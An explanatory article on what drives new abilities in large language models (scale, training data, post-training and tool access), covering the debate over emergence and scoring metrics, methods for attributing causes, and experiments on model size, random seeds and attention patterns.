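# Are new abilities in large AI models driven by scale, training data or tool access?

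## What are the possible causes of a new ability, and what would show which one was at work?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which a developer trains to predict text. These models now write software, answer graduate-level science questions and, once a developer connects them to a computer, carry out multi-step tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, notes that leading systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do when ChatGPT launched three years earlier.

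People disagree about why a newer model can do something its predecessors could not. The newer model is usually larger, but its developer has usually also trained it on different text, added further stages of training, and given it tools such as a web browser or a place to run code. The cause matters in practice. If an ability to hack comes from the size of a training run, a government can look for it by watching large training runs, but if it comes from tools, someone can add it long after the model has been checked, by writing new software around the model.

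### What counts as an emergent ability

Researchers call such an ability emergent. The word comes from the study of complex systems, such as ant colonies and markets, whose behaviour is hard to work out from their parts. It has a narrower meaning in work on language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones do not. Most of the academic literature uses this definition, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

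One of the examples is arithmetic, tested with sums and differences of three-digit numbers and products of two-digit numbers. Small versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, scored close to zero even as the training runs grew by several orders of magnitude. At 13 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training, the score jumped well above chance. Google's LaMDA made the same jump at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations, both roughly five times as many. Wei and colleagues write that the scale at which an ability first appears "is not an immutable property of the ability", and that with better training data it may appear in a smaller model.

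The definition is broader than the way people use it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the wording mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper relies on both. An ability that improved steadily with model size would meet the definition. This matters little for a question about causes, because a gradual gain needs explaining as much as a sudden one. How much of the suddenness comes from the scoring is a separate question.

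Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell have proposed a stricter test for calling an ability "emergent", which Berti and colleagues adopt. Researchers must be able to point to a mechanism inside the network, meaning a compact description that predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual parameters. Nobody has yet applied this test to most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued. Even if researchers fully understood how a network adds numbers, they would still have to find out what its developer changed to produce that mechanism.

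The definition's use of size is more awkward. It sorts abilities by whether larger models have them, so a reader can easily conclude that size produced them. Wei and colleagues do not claim this. They suggest viewing emergence as "a function of many correlated variables", of which size is one.

### Scale, data, post-training and tools

Scale is the size of the training run. Three quantities measure it: the number of parameters (N), the number of tokens, meaning words or fragments of words, that the model reads in training (D), and the training compute (C), which is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For the standard design of language model a simple approximation connects them:

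C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust that parameter. Wei and colleagues list the largest GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Dividing the operations by 6 × 175 billion gives about 300 billion tokens. The same calculation for the 13-billion-parameter version, which used 2.3 × 10²² operations, also gives about 300 billion. OpenAI therefore increased the number of parameters between these two models but kept the amount of text about the same, and only the larger model showed an ability to do sums with four- and five-digit numbers. This is a fairly clear case of an ability that appeared with more parameters rather than more text.

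The three measures of scale (parameters, training tokens and compute) do not always increase together. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla were each trained with roughly 5 × 10²³ operations. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and, by the same formula, about 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Both scored well above chance on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects on which models of around 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing. Because the two models used nearly the same compute but differed fourfold in parameters, a claim that an ability requires a certain scale has to specify the measure.

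Training data can differ in amount, quality and content. The amount, D, is also part of scale, because doubling the text at a fixed model size doubles the compute. Quality depends on how developers clean the data before training, for example by removing duplicates and filtering out junk. Content includes how much of the text is computer code, how much is in Persian, and whether there are laboratory protocols. Some developers remove dangerous knowledge before training because they assume that certain abilities depend on content.

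All of this concerns pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Researchers track its progress by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The next stage, post-training, includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, based on human judgements or automatic checks, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct.

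Comparing models with similar pre-training loss helps separate the effects of pre-training from those of later stages. Kaplan (2026), writing on behalf of the developer Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pre-training loss but overall capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o3 also writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and so uses more computing power on each question.

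Tool access covers every means a model has to act outside its own text, including running code, searching the web and operating a computer. Tools come as part of a scaffold (or harness), the software around the model. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026), the scaffold on coding tasks controls what information reaches the model, which tools it can use, how many times it can retry and how the final answer is chosen. An agent is a model that works inside a scaffold on a task of many steps. It helps to distinguish tools from scaffolds because a model can make more use of the same code-running tool in one scaffold than in another.

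These causes overlap. Tool use usually depends on post-training, where the model learns how to call a tool. In distillation, developers train a small model on text written by a stronger model, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. The small model gets its new ability from data, but that data would not exist without the stronger model and the scale of its training.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

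New models usually differ from old ones in several ways, so the effect of one difference can be mistaken for that of another. Statisticians call this confounding. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM (2022) scored above chance, while GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters, and LaMDA, at 137 billion, scored close to chance. PaLM had also used less training compute, so greater scale cannot be the explanation. Wei and colleagues suggest that the cause may be better training data, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, or a design change such as splitting numbers into single digits. They add that no study has removed the differences one by one, because doing so would cost too much.

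Comparisons between developers have the same weakness to a greater degree. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of an annual report on AI, states that an open model called OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this solely to pruning, deduplicating and curating the data. But the two models differ in far more than data curation. The chapter's heading for the finding mentions post-training as well as data quality, and the accompanying chart shows OLMo 3 in last place on a 2025 mathematics competition, with 78.1% where the other models score above 91%. The comparison does establish that a model can match Grok 4 on those benchmarks without being as large, but how much of the size difference curation made up for remains unknown.

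Outsiders could correct for some of this if developers published what they had changed, but few do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosures. The average was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Changes to the index's criteria and the addition of new companies may account for part of the fall, but some companies did disclose less than before. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports, so an apparent new ability may partly be familiarity with the questions.

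Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems, although outsiders can still estimate compute. A researcher who has a number for compute but none for data quality may therefore credit compute with gains that better data produced.

For agents, the effects of the model and the scaffold are confounded. Bulut examined 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for agents to fix. Of the 111 models in those runs, 93 appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. When a model and a scaffold have only been tested together, the results can't show which of them was responsible for the score.

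Even a good record of one factor can leave the cause open. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss (in units of log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. More compute, better data or a better training method could each explain the faster fall. So could more code in the training data, because the test sample is code.

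### What "caused by" means

Saying that a factor caused an ability means that the model would have lacked the ability if only that factor had been different. The claim must also specify the alternative, because a planning module may seem useful compared with no planning but useless compared with another module. *Who's the MVP?* (2025), a benchmark for agents, swaps default modules for test variants in every possible combination. Its scores therefore measure how much better a variant is than the default, not how much better it is than having no such module.

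A guess about the cause can easily be wrong, as an early test called Word in Context shows. In it, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that reading text in only one direction was the problem, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. PaLM also reads in one direction, but its score rose above chance when Google later enlarged it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues conclude that further scaling was enough. That is true within the PaLM family, but PaLM's result does not show whether a two-directional GPT-3 would also have beaten chance.

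An ability can also have two causes. Answering questions in Persian required both PaLM's training data and 62 billion parameters. Smaller models with the same data failed, as did larger models with other data. The 62-billion-parameter model would have lacked the ability if it had been smaller or trained on other data, so scale and data each caused it.

Any such comparison assumes that both models had a fair chance to show what they can do. As CSET notes, evaluations can generally show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Asking a model to think step by step, for example, can make it much better at mathematics without further training. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. If researchers have put more effort into elicitation for the newer model, that extra effort explains part of the gap between the two.

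Broad statements about what drives AI progress often leave out what is being compared. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power during use. Both could be right. If reinforcement learning improves a strong base model a great deal but a weak one only a little, then removing either the strong base model or the reinforcement learning eliminates most of the gain.

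### When two causes work together

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. For example, a developer could check whether model size and tool access interact by testing a small and a large model on the same tasks, each with and without a tool for running code.

| | Without tool | With tool | Gain from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
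| Large model | 15% | 60% | 45 points |
| Gain from the larger model | 10 points | 50 points | |

The tool adds 5 points to the small model's score and 45 to the large model's. The interaction is the difference between those gains, 40 points, and the bottom row gives the same figure (50 − 10). Without any interaction, the large model with the tool would score 5 + 5 + 10 = 20%. Some interactions disappear on a scale other than percentage points, but this one remains when measured in odds. The tool roughly doubles the small model's odds of success. Doubling the large model's odds in the same way would raise its score from 15% to about 27%, still far below the 60% it scores with the tool.

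The score rises by 55 points from the lowest value in the table to the highest, but how much of that gain is credited to the model and how much to the tool depends on which the developer changes first. If the developer upgrades the model first, the upgrade adds 10 points and the tool then adds 45. If the developer adds the tool first, it adds 5 points and the model upgrade then adds 50. Both calculations are correct, but the tool contributes more in the first and the model contributes more in the second.

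The Shapley value, a method from the theory of cooperative games, averages over the possible orders:

- Model: (10 + 50) / 2 = 30 points
- Tool: (45 + 5) / 2 = 25 points

With more factors, each factor's share is still what it contributes when added, averaged over every possible order of adding the factors. The number of combinations to test doubles with every factor, so three factors need eight measurements and five need 32. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which applies the method to an agent's tools, lists the properties that make it the only fair division: the shares add up to the whole, equal contributors get equal shares, a factor that never changes the result gets no share, and the shares from separate games can be added together.

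Even a fair division of credit is a convention. Of the 55 points, 40 appear only when the larger model and the tool are both present, and the Shapley value assigns 20 of them to each. Someone who reads "30 points for the model" might expect to keep 30 points without the tool, but would keep only 10. Reporting the separate effects (10 for the model and 5 for the tool) along with the interaction (40) avoids that mistake. The result also depends on the score used. *AgentSHAP* measures how closely an answer produced with some of the tools resembles the answer produced with all of them, so a tool can get a high value by changing the answer without improving it.

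Causes can interact, so that a component that raises one model's score lowers another's. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (a prompt that asks the model to assess its own work after each step). On questions that require facts from several documents, tool use accounted for 70% of the total absolute Shapley value for an 8-billion-parameter model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered that model's score by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family by 0.072. A researcher who had tested only the small model would have discarded reflection. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from single runs, and ten repeated runs on the smaller model put the loss nearer 0.04. Liu also cautions that the two models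 differ in training compute and architecture as well as in parameters.

Bulut reports a similar pattern among coding agents. A scaffold built by the company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53% of faults repaired, but gave GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%. GPT-4o reached 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that with such interactions, changing the scaffold can change which model looks strongest. But interactions need not be large. Bulut finds that adding a model effect to a scaffold effect comes close to the actual results across the whole leaderboard. In Liu's data for the 8-billion-parameter model, a simple sum of component effects predicts scores better than an equation that includes interactions between pairs. The 40 points in the invented example are at the high end of what anyone should expect without evidence.

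The benefit of a training method can also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The design might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 for a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 for one of 10²⁵. A study that used only small models would then miss most of the benefit.

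### Research designs

Researchers have five main ways of telling the causes apart, which differ in cost and in how well they deal with confounding:

- In controlled training runs, they train models from scratch and vary chosen factors on purpose, as Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did by combining model recipes and text collections from different years, with at most 10¹⁹ operations per run, about 30,000 times less than the largest GPT-3 used.
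- In an ablation, they remove one component from a finished system and record the drop in score, which includes every interaction between that component and the rest (45 points for the tool in the large model above).
- To equalise models before testing, they give all of them the same further training on the task, so that a model whose developer happened to include similar material has no head start.
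- In crossed trials, they run several models in each of several scaffolds and can then measure the interaction directly.
- In a regression on published models, they fit an equation to the scores of models that already exist, which is cheap and covers the largest systems but leaves the confounding in place, since nobody varied the factors separately.

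## How much of the suddenness comes from the way an ability is scored?

Many abilities look sudden because scores stay near zero in one model after another and then rise sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method often produces this pattern. In their view, the models improve steadily, but a strict score barely moves until the models are nearly perfect at each small part of the task.

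### Why steady improvement can look like a jump

Exact-match accuracy gives an answer full credit if every token is correct, and otherwise none. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

accuracy ≈ pᴸ

For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Fully correct answers (p¹⁰) | Average number of wrong tokens |
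|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising p from 50% to 80% adds 11 points of accuracy, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds about 55. The right-hand column shows a partial-credit score, which improves in proportion to p. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo use a similar score called token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

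Scale is linked to accuracy through the loss, which for a single token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Across a family of models, loss tends to fall smoothly as size increases. Suppose p is 50% in the smallest model and the loss halves with every tenfold increase in parameters. Each halving changes accuracy to its square root, so over four increases accuracy on ten-token answers rises from 0.1% to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. Someone who tested only the first, second and fourth models would see an apparent jump from 3% to 42%, although the loss fell at a constant rate.

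Small tests exaggerate the suddenness. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, so it seems to lack the ability. The formula is only an approximation because its independence assumption is false for real models, as the paper acknowledges.

On multiple-choice questions, the usual score gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. With two options, a model that raises this probability from 40% to 49% still gets no credit, and at 51% it gets full credit. The Brier score avoids this threshold. It squares the difference between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for any other), then adds up the results. In this example, the Brier score improves from 0.72 at 40% to 0.52 at 49% and 0.48 at 51%, where lower is better.

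### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four models from the GPT-3 family with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. As the models got larger, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped, but scores for the same outputs based on token edit distance improved gradually. They also generated more test questions, which showed that even the smallest models were above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

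"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also surveyed the jumps that others had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of them appeared under just two of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The paper argues that this doesn't just reflect how common those two metrics are, because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways and the jumps are missing under the other metrics. On tasks where LaMDA's score had jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. Chance may also explain some of the jumps. With about 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, there are nearly 90,000 curves, and some will look abrupt by accident.

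Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, small networks compressed images and then reconstructed them, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. In another experiment, a model had to classify several handwritten characters and got credit only if all were right. This scoring also produced a jump.

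The image experiments show that a strict score is enough to create a jump, but not that strict scores created every jump in language models. The paper explicitly leaves open the possibility that some abilities do appear abruptly.

### Objections to the argument

Berti and colleagues question the arithmetic results. If a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, token edit distance counts one wrong digit, although the answer is off by 7,000. A model could therefore improve on this metric without getting much better at addition. They also note that the plots with extra test data use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks modest. This second criticism partly misses the point, because pᴸ implies a steep rise in accuracy, and the paper claims that this rise follows predictably from p. But they are right that the paper judged the match between formula and data by eye,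 without error bounds or statistical tests.

They also question how the BIG-Bench survey identified possible jumps. The automatic part used an emergence score, which divides the gap between the best and worst results by the typical step from one model to the next. According to Berti and colleagues, a score had to exceed 100 to count. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump. This problem does not affect the 92% figure, which comes from jumps Wei labelled by hand.

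Another objection is that scores on some tasks jump even when the metric gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues list modified arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet and translation from French to English. Some of these results rely on BLEU, a translation metric that counts the short word sequences an answer shares with a reference. BLEU's partial credit isn't proportional to the number of correct words. It takes a geometric mean of the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence scores zero. In simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, BLEU fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. A jump in BLEU is therefore weak evidence against their argument that the scoring produces the suddenness.

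Results based on loss are more informative. Wei and colleagues examined three text-generation tasks on which LaMDA's score had jumped. The loss on the correct answers was already improving while the error rate was still close to 100%, which supports the mirage argument. But the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the scale where the score took off, so the rate of improvement changed there too. A jump on MMLU also remains when performance is measured with the Brier score. Random variation between training runs can make a curve look more abrupt or smoother than the underlying trend.

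*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, finds that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during single training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports one such case, in which several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted together. However, an abrupt change during one model's training is different from a jump between small and large models.

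Evidence from large numbers of models suggests that abilities change gradually. Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, analysed two sets of published models (1,186 and 4,569) and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But pooling so many model families could hide jumps if each family jumps at a different size.

### When only a complete success counts

For many real tasks, a partly correct result is useless. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a nearly correct password does not open an account. Exact match is the right score for such tasks, and a sudden jump in that score matters to users whatever its mathematical cause. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric depends on what people care about.

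The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use p for the chance of getting one step right and calculate how long a task can be before the chance of completing it drops to one half:

number of steps ≈ ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives about 7 steps at p = 90%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long.

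A real model's accuracy per step, p, is not constant. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total while looking up one number per turn, and gave them the numbers and the plan. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Part of the reason is that models make more errors after seeing their own earlier errors. The researchers confirmed this by inserting mistakes into the record of previous turns. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

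The formula can also underestimate the chance of success, because it counts any error as failure of the whole task. An agent that runs its program, sees it fail and fixes the fault has a better chance than pᴸ. If recovery is impossible, a ten-step attack on a computer network would succeed 11% of the time when p is 80% and 60% of the time when p is 95%. The increase in danger would be real, but an evaluator could predict it by measuring single steps.

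### Predicting a jump from smaller models

If the underlying quantities improve smoothly, researchers should be able to forecast scores before training a large model. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did so at Apple with 130 training experiments and 12 benchmarks. They found that a simple equation fits accuracy well when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed:

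−ln(accuracy) = A / Cᵅ

Here C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The mirage argument leads to the same form, since −ln(pᴸ) is L times the loss per token, and loss also tends to follow a power law. The equation predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute with an average error of 2 percentage points. But Krajewski and colleagues left out scores less than 5 points above chance as too noisy, so their method predicts how an ability grows once it is visible, not when it will first appear.

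van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackle that earlier stage by giving models hints. A hint can be part of a worked solution, or a stronger model that has seen the solution can influence each choice of token. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that score close to zero without it. The researchers fit one equation to compute and help together, then set the help to zero.

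Researchers tested the hinted method on Delphi, a series of models trained on one data recipe. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² operations get at most about 2% right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model trained with 10²³ operations scored 25.9%, and the hinted method predicted this to within 3 points using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations. A standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. The method needs a verified solution to every problem and repeated training runs at each size. With a single run at each size, its average error over nine forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

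Switching to a continuous metric does not always make scores track compute closely. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five model families on multiple-choice tests. On one science exam, the log probability of the correct answer tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the available options reduced that share to 40%, and the Brier score did not restore it. This is because the probabilities of the wrong options also change as models grow. A model that gives the correct option a 40% probability will choose it if the other 60% is spread evenly over three wrong options, but not if it all falls on one.

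A model's loss can fall without its score improving on every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance on some tasks levels off or gets worse with scale. Its network for forecasting task performance, trained on the records of published models, had an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for standard S-shaped curves.

### Sudden or gradual, the cause is still open

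The mirage argument concerns how a change in p shows up in the score, not what changed p. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo write p as a function of the number of parameters, but cleaner data, reinforcement learning or a calculator could also raise it and produce the same jump. A successful forecast from small models does not show that size is the only possible cause either, because the forecast holds the training recipe fixed.

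The scoring can also distort a comparison between causes. Suppose a larger model and better data each halve the loss per token, independently of each other. If the model starts with a 50% chance of getting each token right, either change alone raises accuracy on ten-token answers from 0.1% to 3.1%, and both together raise it to 17.7%. Adding the two separate gains would give only about 6%. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would therefore find an interaction of 11.5 percentage points between size and data, even though they affect the loss independently. Researchers can check for this by reporting the loss, or the success rate at each step, alongside the final score.

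## What does scale change when the training data are held fixed?

Size and data usually change together, so the cleanest way to study size is to train several models on identical text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pythia* with eight models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order and with the same batch size. The researchers also saved 154 copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training, so anyone can compare a large and a small model after both have been trained on the same text. If only the large one can do a task, a difference in text cannot be the reason.

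Other things still change with model size. The largest model used about 170 times as much compute as the smallest, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of extra parameters and extra compute. The smallest model was trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter, and the largest on only 25. Biderman and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the largest.

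Even when models were trained on identical text, the effect of the data depended on model size. Biderman and colleagues compared accuracy on a task with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text. From about 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did better on questions whose terms were more common. Smaller models showed almost no such pattern.

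### Capacity and interference

Rare material is where larger models gain most, according to Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They start from the standard equation for pre-training loss:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. With unlimited text, the last term disappears but the middle one remains. A much smaller model would still have a higher loss than a large one, so it must never learn something in the data. Huang and colleagues treat this as motivation rather than proof, because the equation may not hold for unlimited text.

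To find out what the small model misses, they trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 tasks, some common and some rare. A network of width N can store N features, and it does best by keeping those with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task

Suppose two tasks make up 99% and 1% of the data, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The best feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.01. Nine features of the common task rank above it, so a network needs a width of 10 before it learns anything about the rare task. If the rare task made up 4% of the data, only four features would rank above it and a width of 5 would be enough. In this setting, more examples of a task can substitute for a larger network.

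Training the small networks for longer did not enable them to learn the rare tasks. The loss stopped improving after 100,000 steps, even when training ran up to ten times as long. The small networks could have learned any one of the rare tasks alone, so the tasks were not too hard for them.

Each batch of examples changes the parameters slightly, and in a narrow network the updates for common tasks undo what a rare example has just taught. This interference is weaker in a wide network, which soon learns the common tasks so well that their updates become weak and leave the rare task's features intact. Huang and colleagues checked this by withholding a rare task for a long stretch, in one case 1,280 steps, and then supplying all the missing examples in a single batch, so that the total number of examples stayed the same. Narrow networks learned the task after each batch and lost it before the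 next, while wide ones kept most of what they had learned and added to it.

They then repeated the work with language models. Using the training pipeline of the open model OLMo, they trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they had inserted examples of two invented tasks. One task was to compare two arbitrary symbols according to a hidden ranking, and the other was a form of addition. The examples appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and they also solved examples they had not seen, so they had not just memorised answers. Spacing the examples further apart raised the loss on the comparison task even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

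The researchers also measured interference directly, as the similarity between the update from ordinary text and the update that would best teach the comparison task. A similarity of 0 means the two are unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model and varied widely from batch to batch, while in the 1-billion-parameter model it was almost exactly 0. This measurement covers only a selected group of neurons in the first layer.

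Huang and colleagues inserted tasks far simpler than writing software or answering exam questions, and they did not test models above 4 billion parameters. They present interference as one of several reasons why larger models learn more. Still, the experiments give a reason to distrust any claim that an ability needs a certain number of parameters, because that number depends on how often the training text contains the task. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples may take fewer resources than enlarging the model.

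### How chance can look like a size threshold

Training begins from random parameter values and usually takes the text in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Most studies of scale train one model per size, so nobody knows whether another seed would have given a different result.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size. In one experiment, they trained 200 models per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that failed. As the models grew, the share scoring above 20% rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

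A hypothetical example shows how this produces an apparent threshold. Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing model sizes. Someone who trains one model per size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, which could come after any of the first three sizes. There is also a 39% chance that a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. Only the average over many seeds would show the steady rise.

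There was also a real threshold, but it was lower. Models with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. When the researchers held the width constant and added layers, some models first became highly successful at three layers, but success became the most common result only with more layers. Researchers who trained only one model of each size would therefore tend to overestimate the minimum size needed.

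These clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the correct answer. Strict scoring, the explanation offered by the mirage argument, therefore does not account for them.

Repeating the experiment with full-size language models would cost too much. Instead, Zhao and colleagues took two finished models from the Qwen2.5 family, replaced part of the top of each network with random values, and trained them further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU questions, some versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while the rest scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. All 80 versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about that level or better.

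Training on more MMLU questions had the same effect as using a larger model. At 5%, most versions of the smaller model failed, and above 20% they all reached roughly the level of guessing or better. The comparison between sizes is imperfect because the larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two. The two clusters also differed mainly in how well they handled the answer format, a modest ability compared with knowing the answers.

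Greater size can lead some models to succeed completely and others to fail completely. In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from text consistent with two rules, only one of which is correct in English. Most models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. Most with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

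### Attention patterns and abrupt learning

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model at the moment it succeeds. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. These models are transformers, the standard design for language models, which use a mechanism called attention to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of which tokens it draws on.

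In the simplest test, the model saw the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8 and had to continue with 9. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned this by the end of training, but some of the smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. In each case the probability of the right answer stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

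At the same point, several heads stopped spreading their attention evenly. One began to attend to the previous token, and another to the position the model had to copy from. To test whether these changes caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, without changing the model's parameters. Copying the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The same method worked on three other tasks, including identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something.

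This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing. But the researchers chose the 16 heads because each one raised the probability of the correct answer on that same prompt, so the effect probably looks somewhat larger than it would with heads chosen independently.

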